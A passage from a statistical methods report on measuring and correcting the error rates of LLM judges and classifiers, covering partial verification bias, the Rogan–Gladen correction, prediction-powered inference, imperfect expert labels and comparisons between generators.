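*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) tests this correction on algorithms that search health records for a disease. In its simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients, doctors reviewed everyone the algorithm flagged and a random sample of the rest. Ignoring the unequal sampling overstated sensitivity by 0.129 and understated specificity by 0.381 on average. Weighting removed nearly all of the bias, leaving an error of about 0.005 in sensitivity. Since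 the Wilson formula doesn't apply to weighted counts, the paper derives the variance from the sampling design and computes the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

Weighted estimates from a small sample are still imprecise. Tang and colleagues also had complete chart reviews for a real group of breast cancer patients, so they could draw repeated samples and compare the estimates with the true values. For recurrence within five years, the algorithm's true sensitivity was 0.68. With 175 reviews of unflagged patients, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.56 and 0.85. Each missed recurrence in the sample stood for about eight in the full group, so one more or one fewer changed the estimate a lot.

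If nobody recorded the selection probabilities, correcting for selection requires an assumption. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses the example of a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 had an angiogram, the definitive test for coronary artery disease. They made up 30% of the patients with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one. Based on those 471 patients alone, the scan's estimated sensitivity is 0.975 and its estimated specificity is 0.144.

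The standard correction takes the share of diseased patients among those examined and applies it to everyone with the same scan result. Of the 427 examined patients with a positive scan, 195 had the disease, which implies about 650 cases among all 1,423 patients with a positive scan. Of the 44 examined patients with a negative scan, 5 had it, which implies about 144 cases among all 1,265 with a negative scan. Sensitivity is then 650/794, or 0.82, and the same steps give a specificity of 0.59.

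This assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had the angiogram were no more likely to be ill than those who did not. A method that replaces this assumption with a statistical model gives 0.71 and 0.64. A developer who selects outputs with a random number generator does not need such an assumption, because the selection probabilities are known exactly.

Labelling only uncertain outputs distorts the rates differently. Topollai and colleagues report that their classifier's mistakes tend to be low-confidence predictions, and suggest sending uncertain cases to an expert. This is a sensible way to run the system, but the labelled sample would contain far more mistakes than usual, so both rates would probably look too low. Weighting can't correct this if confident outputs could never be selected, because the experts would never see a confident mistake.

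The better approach is to divide the outputs into bands by score, sample at random within every band, and weight each band's results by its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show that this works even when the scores are poor estimates of the probability of being right. They used it to estimate the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice benchmark. With 200 labels, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger bands received proportionally more labels, and by 4.6 points when every band received the same number.

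### Dividing labels between good and bad outputs

A random sample from a good generator contains few bad outputs, so it says little about specificity. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two classes. It aims for the shortest interval around the success rate after correction for the classifier's errors:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se))

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable outputs to label, and p is the reported fraction. A class needs more labels when it makes up more of the outputs or when the classifier errs on it more often. Se and Sp are unknown at the start, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten outputs from each class to estimate them roughly.

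With the contract classifier's rates and the reported fraction of 67.5%, the rule would assign 103 of 200 labels to acceptable outputs and 97 to unacceptable ones. The rule is an approximation for classifiers whose rates are both close to 1. Choi and colleagues derive a more general version that uses the true success rate in place of p. If that rate were 60%, their formula would assign 94 labels to acceptable outputs and 106 to unacceptable ones.

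Neither version is easy to follow, because an output's class is unknown until an expert labels it. At a success rate of 60%, the experts would have to label about 243 outputs to find 97 unacceptable ones. They would also have labelled about 146 acceptable ones, and there is no reason to discard the extra labels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this screening work but leave it out of their comparison.

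The gain can also be small. In this example, a random sample of 200 would contain about 120 acceptable and 80 unacceptable outputs, and the calibration sample's contribution to the standard error would be only about 3% larger than with the best division. A random sample is a good default, and the rule is more useful for checking whether one class is badly short of labels.

Searching for bad outputs among the rejected ones is a poor way to estimate specificity. In the invented example, labelling all 92 rejected outputs and 27 accepted ones gives a specificity interval of about 0.59 to 0.79. A simple random sample of 119 outputs would contain fewer bad outputs but give a narrower interval, about 0.63 to 0.76. The main uncertainty about specificity is how many bad outputs the classifier has accepted, and only labels on accepted outputs can reduce it. For sensitivity, labels on rejected outputs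 are the most informative.

Measuring specificity can take a discouraging number of labels. Estimating a specificity of 0.70 to within ±0.10 takes about 80 unacceptable outputs, and estimating it to within ±0.05 takes about 320. If 60% of outputs are acceptable, a random sample needs roughly 200 outputs to include 80 unacceptable ones, and roughly 800 to include 320. If 90% are acceptable, those sample sizes rise to 800 and 3,200.

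### Judges that accept too readily

Specificity deserves this effort because prompted judges often fail on it. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, National University of Singapore) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those six took about 200 hours.

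Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, such as a wrong correction or a comment on code that the student hadn't written. These misses had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Even a judge that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would be about 91% accurate on this mix, but its J would be only 0.21.

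Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback but recognising only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest figure among the 14 judges. Jain and colleagues present this as another sign of unreliability. By J, however, it did better than the typical judge (0.37 against roughly 0.21), although its accuracy on the same mix would be only about 82%.

When failures are rare, it takes many labels to estimate specificity precisely. The study's experts labelled 873 pieces of feedback from Claude Opus 3, and only 40 were invalid. If a judge caught 10 of those 40, the interval for its specificity would be 0.14 to 0.40.

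These results come from one task and from models that are now old, but Choi and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in GPT-5.5. When it judged other models' answers to questions about images, it accepted 84% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The prompted LLaMA judge in the contract study erred in the opposite direction, rejecting nearly half of the acceptable revisions. A developer therefore has to measure both error rates, because the direction of a judge's errors can't be assumed.

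### When the expert labels are wrong

So far we have treated the expert's label as the truth. But experts sometimes make mistakes, and weak labels, such as the contract team's tracked edits, are wrong more often. If these label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, we can easily calculate how much they distort the classifier's measured error rates.

Let r₁ be the share of outputs labelled acceptable that really are acceptable, and r₀ the share labelled unacceptable that really are unacceptable. Then

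measured Se = r₁ × Se + (1 − r₁) × (1 − Sp)

measured Sp = r₀ × Sp + (1 − r₀) × (1 − Se)

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives

measured J = (r₁ + r₀ − 1) × J

Suppose a classifier has a true sensitivity of 0.9 and a true specificity of 0.7, and 90% of the labels in each group are right. The measured sensitivity is then 0.84 and the measured specificity is 0.64, so J falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The classifier appears worse than it is because the experts' mistakes are counted as its errors. More labels of the same quality only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

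A developer who knows r₁ and r₀ can solve these equations for the true rates. To estimate r₁ and r₀, the developer could ask a more senior panel to re-examine a random sample of each group. Choi and colleagues also include their own extension for imperfect human labels.

When the labels and the classifier share mistakes, the measured rates can instead be too high. This is a real risk in the contract study because the tracked-edit rule supplied the labels for all but 24 of the 430 real revisions, and those revisions also shaped the classifier's training text. If the rule often labels a certain kind of bad clause acceptable, the classifier could learn to accept such clauses, and the test would count those wrong verdicts as correct. The sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.70 could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of agreement with the company's lawyers, and their intervals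 do not include this uncertainty.

Disagreement between competent experts is a different problem, because there may be no mistake to correct. One solution is a fixed procedure for reaching a final label. VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that check answers to reasoning questions, used at least two people to label each answer and a third to settle disagreements. It also helps to calculate Se and Sp against each expert separately. If specificity is 0.70 against one lawyer's labels and 0.55 against another's, readers should see both figures. To help decide whether the classifier can replace the experts, a separate test compares its agreement with them to their agreement with each other.

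### What can be learned without expert labels

Consistency is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, though it is sometimes offered as such. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined reliability statistics borrowed from educational testing, which need no expert labels. One of them, KR-20, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on error-free verdicts for the same items, although the judge had an error rate of 4.72%. In simulations with that error rate held fixed, changing the test items moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, so the statistic depends far more on the items than on the judge.

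Latent-class models treat the true label as hidden and estimate the error rates that best explain how often several judges agree. Dawid and Skene developed the approach for human raters in 1979. Three judges can produce eight patterns of accept and reject. Because the shares of these patterns must add up to 1, the data supply seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns: the true success rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two judges would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

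The solution assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, so one judge's mistake on a bad output doesn't make another's more likely. It also assumes that the judges do better than chance, with J above 0. Without this second assumption, the data would fit equally well if all the good and bad labels were swapped. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that the best way to combine independent judges' verdicts gives a judge positive weight only if its J is above 0, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

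Language models often violate the independence assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that they share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods, so their errors can be related in any way. Without independence, the verdicts alone no longer determine the error rates. The success rate can still be bounded, but informative bounds need outside evidence about the judges' accuracy.

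The Singapore results suggest this dependence. If 14 judges each caught 25% of the invalid feedback independently, a majority vote would catch only about 4% of it. The actual majority vote caught 19.2%, so the judges tended to catch the same invalid feedback.

Asking one judge the same question many times is even worse. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from seven open-weight models, under three prompts and on two sets of VerifyBench items. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A standard latent-class model treated the repeated agreement as a sign of accuracy and underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. Its 95% intervals for the false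 acceptance rate (1 − Sp) never contained the value calculated from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, which in general requires at least five verdicts per item. On the balanced set, about 90% of the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value. But the intervals were 0.53 wide on average, about half of the possible range, so they were not very informative. The estimated share of correct answers was off by 0.027 on average when J was above 0.8, and by 0.335 when J was below 0.2. The method works best for judges that are already good, and a developer needs some expert labels to know whether a judge is good.

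A few labels also improved the estimates directly. In the settings where J was above 0, revealing the true labels for 10% of the items (10 or 15 items) cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027. Zhang and Martinez chose those items so that the mix of right and wrong answers matched the full set. A developer could not do this in advance, so a random sample would help somewhat less.

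## Correcting the reported success fraction

A developer who has estimated the classifier's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate the true success rate from the reported fraction. The arithmetic is simple, but the two rates are usually estimated from few expert labels, so the corrected figure is uncertain too.

### How far off the reported fraction is

The starting point is the earlier equation for the reported fraction:

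p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the error in the reported fraction:

p − θ = (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ) − (1 − Se) × θ

The first term counts bad outputs that the classifier accepts, and the second counts good outputs that it rejects. The two cancel when

θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

Below this crossing point p is too high, and above it p is too low.

The contract classifier has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.70, so the reported and true success fractions are equal at about 79%. Reported scores would range from about 30% for a generator that never wrote an acceptable clause to 92% for one that always did. The lowest figure in the contract study, 59.1%, is therefore only 29 points above the bottom of that range.

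### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for θ gives

θ = (p − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the score that a generator would get if all its outputs were failures. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, restores differences in quality that the classifier's errors have shrunk. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

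The table applies the correction to the four published acceptance rates. The corrected figures and their 95% margins are this report's calculations and do not appear in the paper by Topollai and colleagues. The margins assume an unlimited number of rewrites. The last column assumes the same classifier error rates, but measured on only the 24 curated examples.

| Generator | Reported | Corrected | Margin, 430 labels | Margin, 24 labels |
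|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf, 1 demonstration | 59.1% | 47% | ±7 points | ±25 points |
| Off the shelf, 5 demonstrations | 67.5% | 60% | ±6 points | ±22 points |
| Trained on the classifier's score, 1 demonstration | 80.8% | 82% | ±5 points | ±22 points |
| Trained on the classifier's score, 5 demonstrations | 81.9% | 84% | ±5 points | ±22 points |

The correction lowers the first two figures by 12 and 7 points and barely changes the last two, which lie near the crossing point. With five demonstrations, the apparent gain from training grows from 14 to 23 points.

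The correction holds only if the classifier has the same error rates on LLaMA's clauses as on the negotiated revisions. That is uncertain for all four generators and least likely for the two trained ones, because training on the classifier's score can change those rates. Any errors in the tracked-edit labels also affect the corrected figures.

The correction also works for more than two verdicts, such as "accept", "accept with edits" and "reject". The developer replaces Se and Sp with a matrix of how often the judge gives each verdict to items in each true category, then inverts it. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers scored on a six-point review scale by a judge biased towards the middle of the scale. The judge put about 312 papers in the "weak accept" category, where 250 belonged. Correction with 200 calibration items reduced the estimate to about 265. Each extra category adds error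 rates to estimate, so the developer may need to merge rare categories.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected figure as

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the classifier has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable outputs in the calibration sample. The first term is the sampling error in p. The second is the uncertainty about specificity, which matters more when many outputs are unacceptable, and the third is the uncertainty about sensitivity, which matters more when many are acceptable. Dividing by J² multiplies all three terms by 2.6 when J is 0.62 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

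For the last contract figure, with n unlimited, the first term is 0, the second is 0.000039 and the third is 0.000180. Dividing their sum by J² gives a variance of 0.00057, so the standard error is 2.4 points and the 95% margin is 4.7 points. Sensitivity accounts for 82% of that variance. For the 59.1% figure, specificity accounts for most of the variance instead, at 88%.

Scoring more outputs reduces only the first term. The paper does not give the number of rewrites. If the team had rewritten each of the 143 revisions labelled unacceptable, the margin on the last figure would be about ±11 points. It would be ±6.1 with 1,000 rewrites and ±4.8 with 10,000. It could not fall below ±4.7 with any number of rewrites.

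The reason is that a good generator and a lenient classifier can produce the same p. Suppose the classifier accepts 67.5% of a million outputs. The true success rate is 55% if the classifier's specificity is 0.62, the lower end of the interval calculated earlier, and 65% if it is 0.77, the upper end. Classifying another million outputs would again give 67.5% in both cases, and distinguishing them requires expert labels.

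The plain margin is also unreliable in small samples. For example, 84% plus or minus 22 points gives an upper limit of 106%. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval, which adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of the calibration sample and makes a similar adjustment to p. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts off anything outside 0 to 100%. For the last contract figure, the adjusted interval runs from 79% to 89% with 430 labels and from 66% to 100% with 24.

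They tested this interval in a simulation with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs (100 good and 100 bad). They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 values of θ from 0 to 1. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every θ. Intervals built from the raw fraction almost never did, except at a few values of θ near the crossing point. At a θ of 50%, for example, the raw figure would be about 60% with a margin of ±3 points, which excludes the true value. The corrected figure would be about 50%, but with a wider margin of ±10 points.

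A simulation like this guarantees that the error rates are the same in both samples. Lee and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Here θ is the share of comparisons that a model wins. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they calibrated on a random 10% of the human-labelled comparisons, tested on the rest, and repeated the split 100 times for each of six models. The correction reduced the average bias for all six. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

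### Corrected figures below zero

The corrected figure is negative if p is lower than 1 − Sp and exceeds 100% if p is higher than Se. For the contract classifier, these limits are 30% and 92%. A raw rate slightly outside them can be due to chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reviews of scientific papers, uses a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 to estimate how often different reviewers' points are similar. It follows the usual practice of setting negative corrected figures to zero, which here applies whenever the raw rate is under 3.2%.

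To compute its intervals, that study draws 82 papers at random with replacement, draws new values of sensitivity and specificity from the distributions implied by the calibration counts, applies the correction, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Because the study draws whole papers, the interval accounts for the similarity of points within a paper. A contract team could resample whole contracts in the same way.

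A corrected fraction far outside the range 0 to 1 usually means that the error rates were estimated from too little data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, had only three labels for estimating specificity on its film data. Three of the four corrected figures for that catalogue fell below zero. On a catalogue of Amazon products, the corrected figures were usable, at 44.4% to 65.4%.

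The correction also cannot recover defects when the judge flags none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that screened a live customer-service system and flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less for any specificity. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 was the share of defect patterns the judge caught, while the flagged rate was based on individual conversation turns. The paper therefore treats its corrected rates for other batches as rough orders of magnitude.

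### Prediction-powered inference

A second approach skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the classifier's net error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general way to combine a few true labels with many machine predictions. For a success rate, the PPI estimate is

θ = p(test) − [p(cal) − y(cal)]

where p(test) is the fraction that the classifier accepts among the outputs without expert labels, p(cal) is the fraction that it accepts in the calibration sample, and y(cal) is the fraction that the experts accept there. The part in brackets is how much the classifier overstates success on the outputs where the truth is known.

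Classifier mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so only the net error changes the reported success fraction. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, a net error of 8 that shifted the overall rate by only 4 points.

PPI takes the classifier's verdicts at face value apart from this net error, which is unwise if the classifier is poor. To fix this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ:

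θ = y(cal) + λ × [p(test) − p(cal)]

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the expert labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best value of the weight λ is the covariance of the expert and classifier verdicts divided by (1 + m/n) times the variance of the classifier's verdicts, where m is the number of calibration outputs. A classifier that agrees closely with the experts gets a high weight, and one no better than chance gets a weight near 0.

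In the invented sample of 200 outputs, the experts accepted 40% and the classifier accepted 54%. Suppose that these outputs were a random sample from one generator and that the classifier accepts 57% of another 5,000 outputs from the same generator. PPI gives 57 − (54 − 40) = 43%. For PPI++, λ is 0.56, so the estimate is 40 + 0.56 × (57 − 54) = 41.7%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.57 − 0.3)/0.6 = 45%.

When Se and Sp come from the same calibration sample, the Rogan–Gladen formula can be rearranged as y(cal) + [p(test) − p(cal)] / J, which is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J. All three methods therefore adjust the experts' 40% using the 3-point difference between the classifier's two acceptance rates, and differ only in the weight applied to that difference.

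| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 40.0% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.56 | 41.7% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 43.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 45.0% | ±9.6 points |

In a random sample, a 3-point difference is mostly due to chance in which outputs the experts were given, so a small adjustment is best. The Rogan–Gladen correction makes too large an adjustment because it assumes the whole difference is a real change in quality that the classifier has understated. In this example, its margin of error is wider than that of the expert labels alone.

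### What has to stay the same

However, the large weight is exactly right when the quality of the outputs has changed. Suppose the developer calibrates on the same 200 outputs, 40% of them acceptable, and then scores an improved generator whose true success rate is 60%. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.9 and 0.7, the classifier accepts 66% of the new outputs. The table shows each method's estimate for a very large test set. The conditions come from Lee and colleagues, and the numbers in the example are calculated.

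| Method | What must be the same in both samples | Estimate (truth: 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | True success rate | 40% |
| PPI++ | Share of good outputs among those accepted, and among those rejected | 47% |
| PPI | The classifier's net error | 52% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 60% |

Lee and colleagues list the condition in the second row under a separate method, conditional calibration, which gives the same result as PPI++ when verdicts are yes-or-no and the test set is large. Their simulation confirmed the pattern. When they held θ at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

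This protection covers only a change in the mix of good and bad outputs. If the new outputs are longer or written in a different style, the classifier may accept bad ones more often, which would bias Rogan–Gladen too. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results, though each group then needs enough labels of its own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls the underlying condition "judge invariance". The same condition determines whether several generators can share one calibration sample.

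When experts label a random sample of the outputs under test, the conditions for every method hold by design, and PPI++ is preferable because it is more precise. Rogan–Gladen gives a wider interval but is preferable when the labels come from an earlier batch with a different success rate and there is good reason to think that the classifier's error rates have not changed.

### How much precision the choice costs

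Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard estimator can be. Maximum likelihood, which picks the values of θ, Se and Sp that best explain all the data at once, is equally precise.

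In their simulations, the methods' interval widths differed greatly when the judge was weak. Each run had 2,000 outputs, of which experts labelled about 20, 100 or 200. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, so that J was 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues then used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of each set, 41 to 49 votes, as labelled. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose widest intervals covered nearly the whole possible range from 0 to 1. Intervals from the raw fraction were narrow, but in some cases none of them contained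 the true win rate.

These results favour PPI++ over the other corrections, but they don't show that the judges were useful. The usual formula would give a 90% interval about 0.25 wide from 41 to 49 votes alone, slightly narrower than any of the corrected intervals.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues' guarantee that PPI++ always improves on the labels alone holds only as the number of labels grows large. With few labels, the estimate of λ is noisy, and the noise can add more error than the judge's verdicts remove. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge and the experts exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50.

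Yes-or-no labels follow a more complicated rule, but the simple one is a useful guide. Chen and colleagues' weakest judges had a correlation of roughly 0.14 with the human votes, which is right at the simple rule's limit for 49 labels. The contract classifier's correlation with the labels on the 430 revisions is about 0.65, calculated from the reconstructed counts. PPI++ would therefore probably help a team with a classifier that good, even with only 24 labels on a random sample of the generator's rewrites.

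Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose λ and estimate θ slightly biases the estimate and tends to make the interval too narrow. To fix this, they split the labels in half, choose λ on one half and estimate θ on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Splitting the labels raises the minimum correlation, which becomes 0.35 with 20 labels in the normal case.

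PPI can also give very inaccurate estimates if the developer feeds it raw scores. In one test, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated models' human win rates from 100 labels and an automatic evaluator's scores. Plain PPI's typical error was about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the labels alone. Errors that large are possible only if many of the scores lie far outside that range. Rescaling the scores with a straight line fitted to the labels made PPI slightly more accurate than the labels alone. Accept-or-reject verdicts avoid the problem because they are already on the right scale.

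### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes the developer needs a decision more than an estimate. A utility might allow a generator to draft clauses only if fewer than 20% of them are unacceptable. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test assumes that the generator fails too often and approves it only on strong evidence to the contrary.

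In this report's notation, the failure rate is 1 − θ. For a limit L on that rate, a generator exactly at the limit would have a share

L′ = Sp × L + (1 − Se) × (1 − L)

of its outputs rejected by the classifier. The developer approves the generator only if the observed share is below L′ by a safety margin. For a 5% risk of wrongly approving a generator at the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, where the variance is

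L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + (1 − L)² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁

These are the same three sources of uncertainty as in the Rogan–Gladen variance.

For the contract classifier and a limit of 20%, L′ is 20.4%. With 430 labels and unlimited rewrites, the margin is 2.5 points, so a generator passes only if the classifier rejects fewer than 17.9% of its rewrites. The best generator narrowly fails because the classifier rejected 18.1% of its rewrites, although its corrected failure rate is only 16%. At a limit of 25%, the cut-off is 21.0% and the generator passes. If the error rates were estimated from only 24 labels, the cut-off at the 25% limit would be 12.4% and the generator would fail. These figures assume that the classifier has the same error rates on the rewrites as on the labelled text.

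If the developer knew the error rates exactly, the safety margin would vanish with enough rewrites and the generator would pass easily at 20%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the rates the "Oracle Gap". In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, every practical method fell well short of a test with known error rates. Tests based on PPI usually approved good models more often than Feng and colleagues' own test did. They defend their test because it shows which of the judge's errors causes the difficulty. Whether it beats a test on the human labels alone depends on how good the judge is.

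Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control the risk in finite samples, but their theorem limits it to 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. With a few dozen labels, or very rare failures, a developer should treat the 5% as approximate. They also warn against using the test's labels to choose the judge, since this makes wrong approvals more likely.

### When the error rates are known only within bounds

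If a developer knows only that the error rates lie within certain ranges, the simplest approach is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction at the ends of those ranges. If the contract classifier's sensitivity is between 0.88 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.62 and 0.77, a reported 81.9% corresponds to a true success rate between 77% and 91%. This range is wider than the ±5 points above because it allows both rates to take their least favourable values at once.

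*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts a maximum-likelihood estimate to judge error rates within set bounds. This stops a few unusual labels from pulling the estimate towards implausible error rates.

Shen and colleagues compute the bounds from the same expert labels, without outside knowledge. The bounds on each error rate mark the range that contains it with 75% probability, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. For example, if a classifier judged 11 of 12 acceptable revisions correctly, its sensitivity would be limited to between 0.75 and 0.95. More labels narrow the range.

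The gains are modest. On the toxic-comment and unsafe-reply data, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more labels would give. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group cut the error by up to about 30%, mostly when there were few labels. This larger gain suggests that a single pair of error rates described these judges poorly.

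If the bounds exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate is biased, and more data does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues showed this for the extreme case in which the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. When failures are rare, a mistake about how often the judge rejects good outputs biases the estimate most, because nearly all outputs are good. Their theory does not cover bounds computed from the labels, so the support for the practical method comes from experiments.

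### When the raw figure is closer to the truth

Correction replaces a systematic error with a random one, which can be larger. This is most likely near the crossing point, where the raw figure happens to be nearly right. If the corrected contract figures are accurate, the raw 81.9% is off by only 1.8 points, while the corrected 84% has a standard error of 2.4 points. Correction clearly helps for the untrained generator with one demonstration, where the raw figure is off by 12 points and the standard error is 3.5 points. If the error rates were estimated from only 24 labels, the standard errors would be 11 to 13 points, and correction would not be expected to improve on any of the four raw figures.

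Lee and colleagues saw the same effect when ranking the six Chatbot Arena models. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts put all six in the right order in 86% of the splits, but after correction with 10% of the data as calibration labels, the order was right in only 46%. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the corrected order was right in 75% of the splits, compared with 61% for the raw order. For two weaker judges, whose raw order was right in at most 7% of the splits, even the 10% calibration sample helped.

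Small calibration samples make the corrected figure less reliable mainly through this random error. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, about three calibration labels at an accuracy of 0.9, or about 30 at 0.6, are enough to make the average bias of the corrected figure smaller than that of the raw one. A useful interval requires far more labels.

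A developer can't choose the raw fraction on the grounds that it might be closer to θ than the corrected estimate, because whether it is closer depends on θ, which is unknown. With very few labels, it is better to report the raw fraction as the classifier's acceptance rate and the wide corrected interval as the evidence about θ.

Correcting with error rates measured on the wrong kind of text can also leave the estimate further from the truth than the reported figure, and the interval does not reflect this error. Suppose the contract classifier were more accurate on LLaMA's clauses than on negotiated revisions, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. A reported 67.5% would then correspond to a true success rate of 69%, so correcting it to 60% would make it less accurate. If the classifier's specificity on LLaMA's clauses were only 0.5, the true rate would be 42%, and the corrected figure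 would still be 18 points too high. In both cases, more labels on negotiated revisions would narrow the interval around 60%. The experts would have to label some of LLaMA's clauses to find the error.

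## Comparing two generators by their classifier scores

Developers often care more about which of two generators is better than about the exact success rate of either. When they compare raw scores from the same frozen classifier, its mistakes cancel only if it makes them at the same rates on both generators' outputs.

### When the error rates are equal

Call the generators A and B. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, subtracting one reported fraction from the other removes the term 1 − Sp and leaves

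p(B) − p(A) = J × [θ(B) − θ(A)]

As long as J is above 0, the better generator gets the higher score, apart from sampling noise. The gap between the scores is J times the true gap, so it understates the difference between the generators.

In the contract study, moving from one demonstration to five raised the off-the-shelf generator's score by 8.4 points. With a J of 0.62, that corresponds to a true gain of 13.6 points. The earlier interval for J, 0.54 to 0.70, gives a range of 12 to 16 points for the gain. This range is narrower than the margins of ±6 and ±7 points on the two corrected success rates because an error in the estimated specificity moves both rates in the same direction. But it ignores sampling noise in the rewrites. If each score came from 143 rewrites, the 8.4-point increase would have a margin of about ±11 points, so the true gain could be zero.

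Detecting a smaller gap takes more outputs. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 55%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. With expert verdicts on separate prompts, that takes about 1,500 outputs from each generator. It takes about 3,700 with a classifier like the contract team's, and about 39,000 with one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6. By the same calculation, the contract study's two trained generators, whose scores differ by 1.1 points, would need about 20,000 rewrites each.

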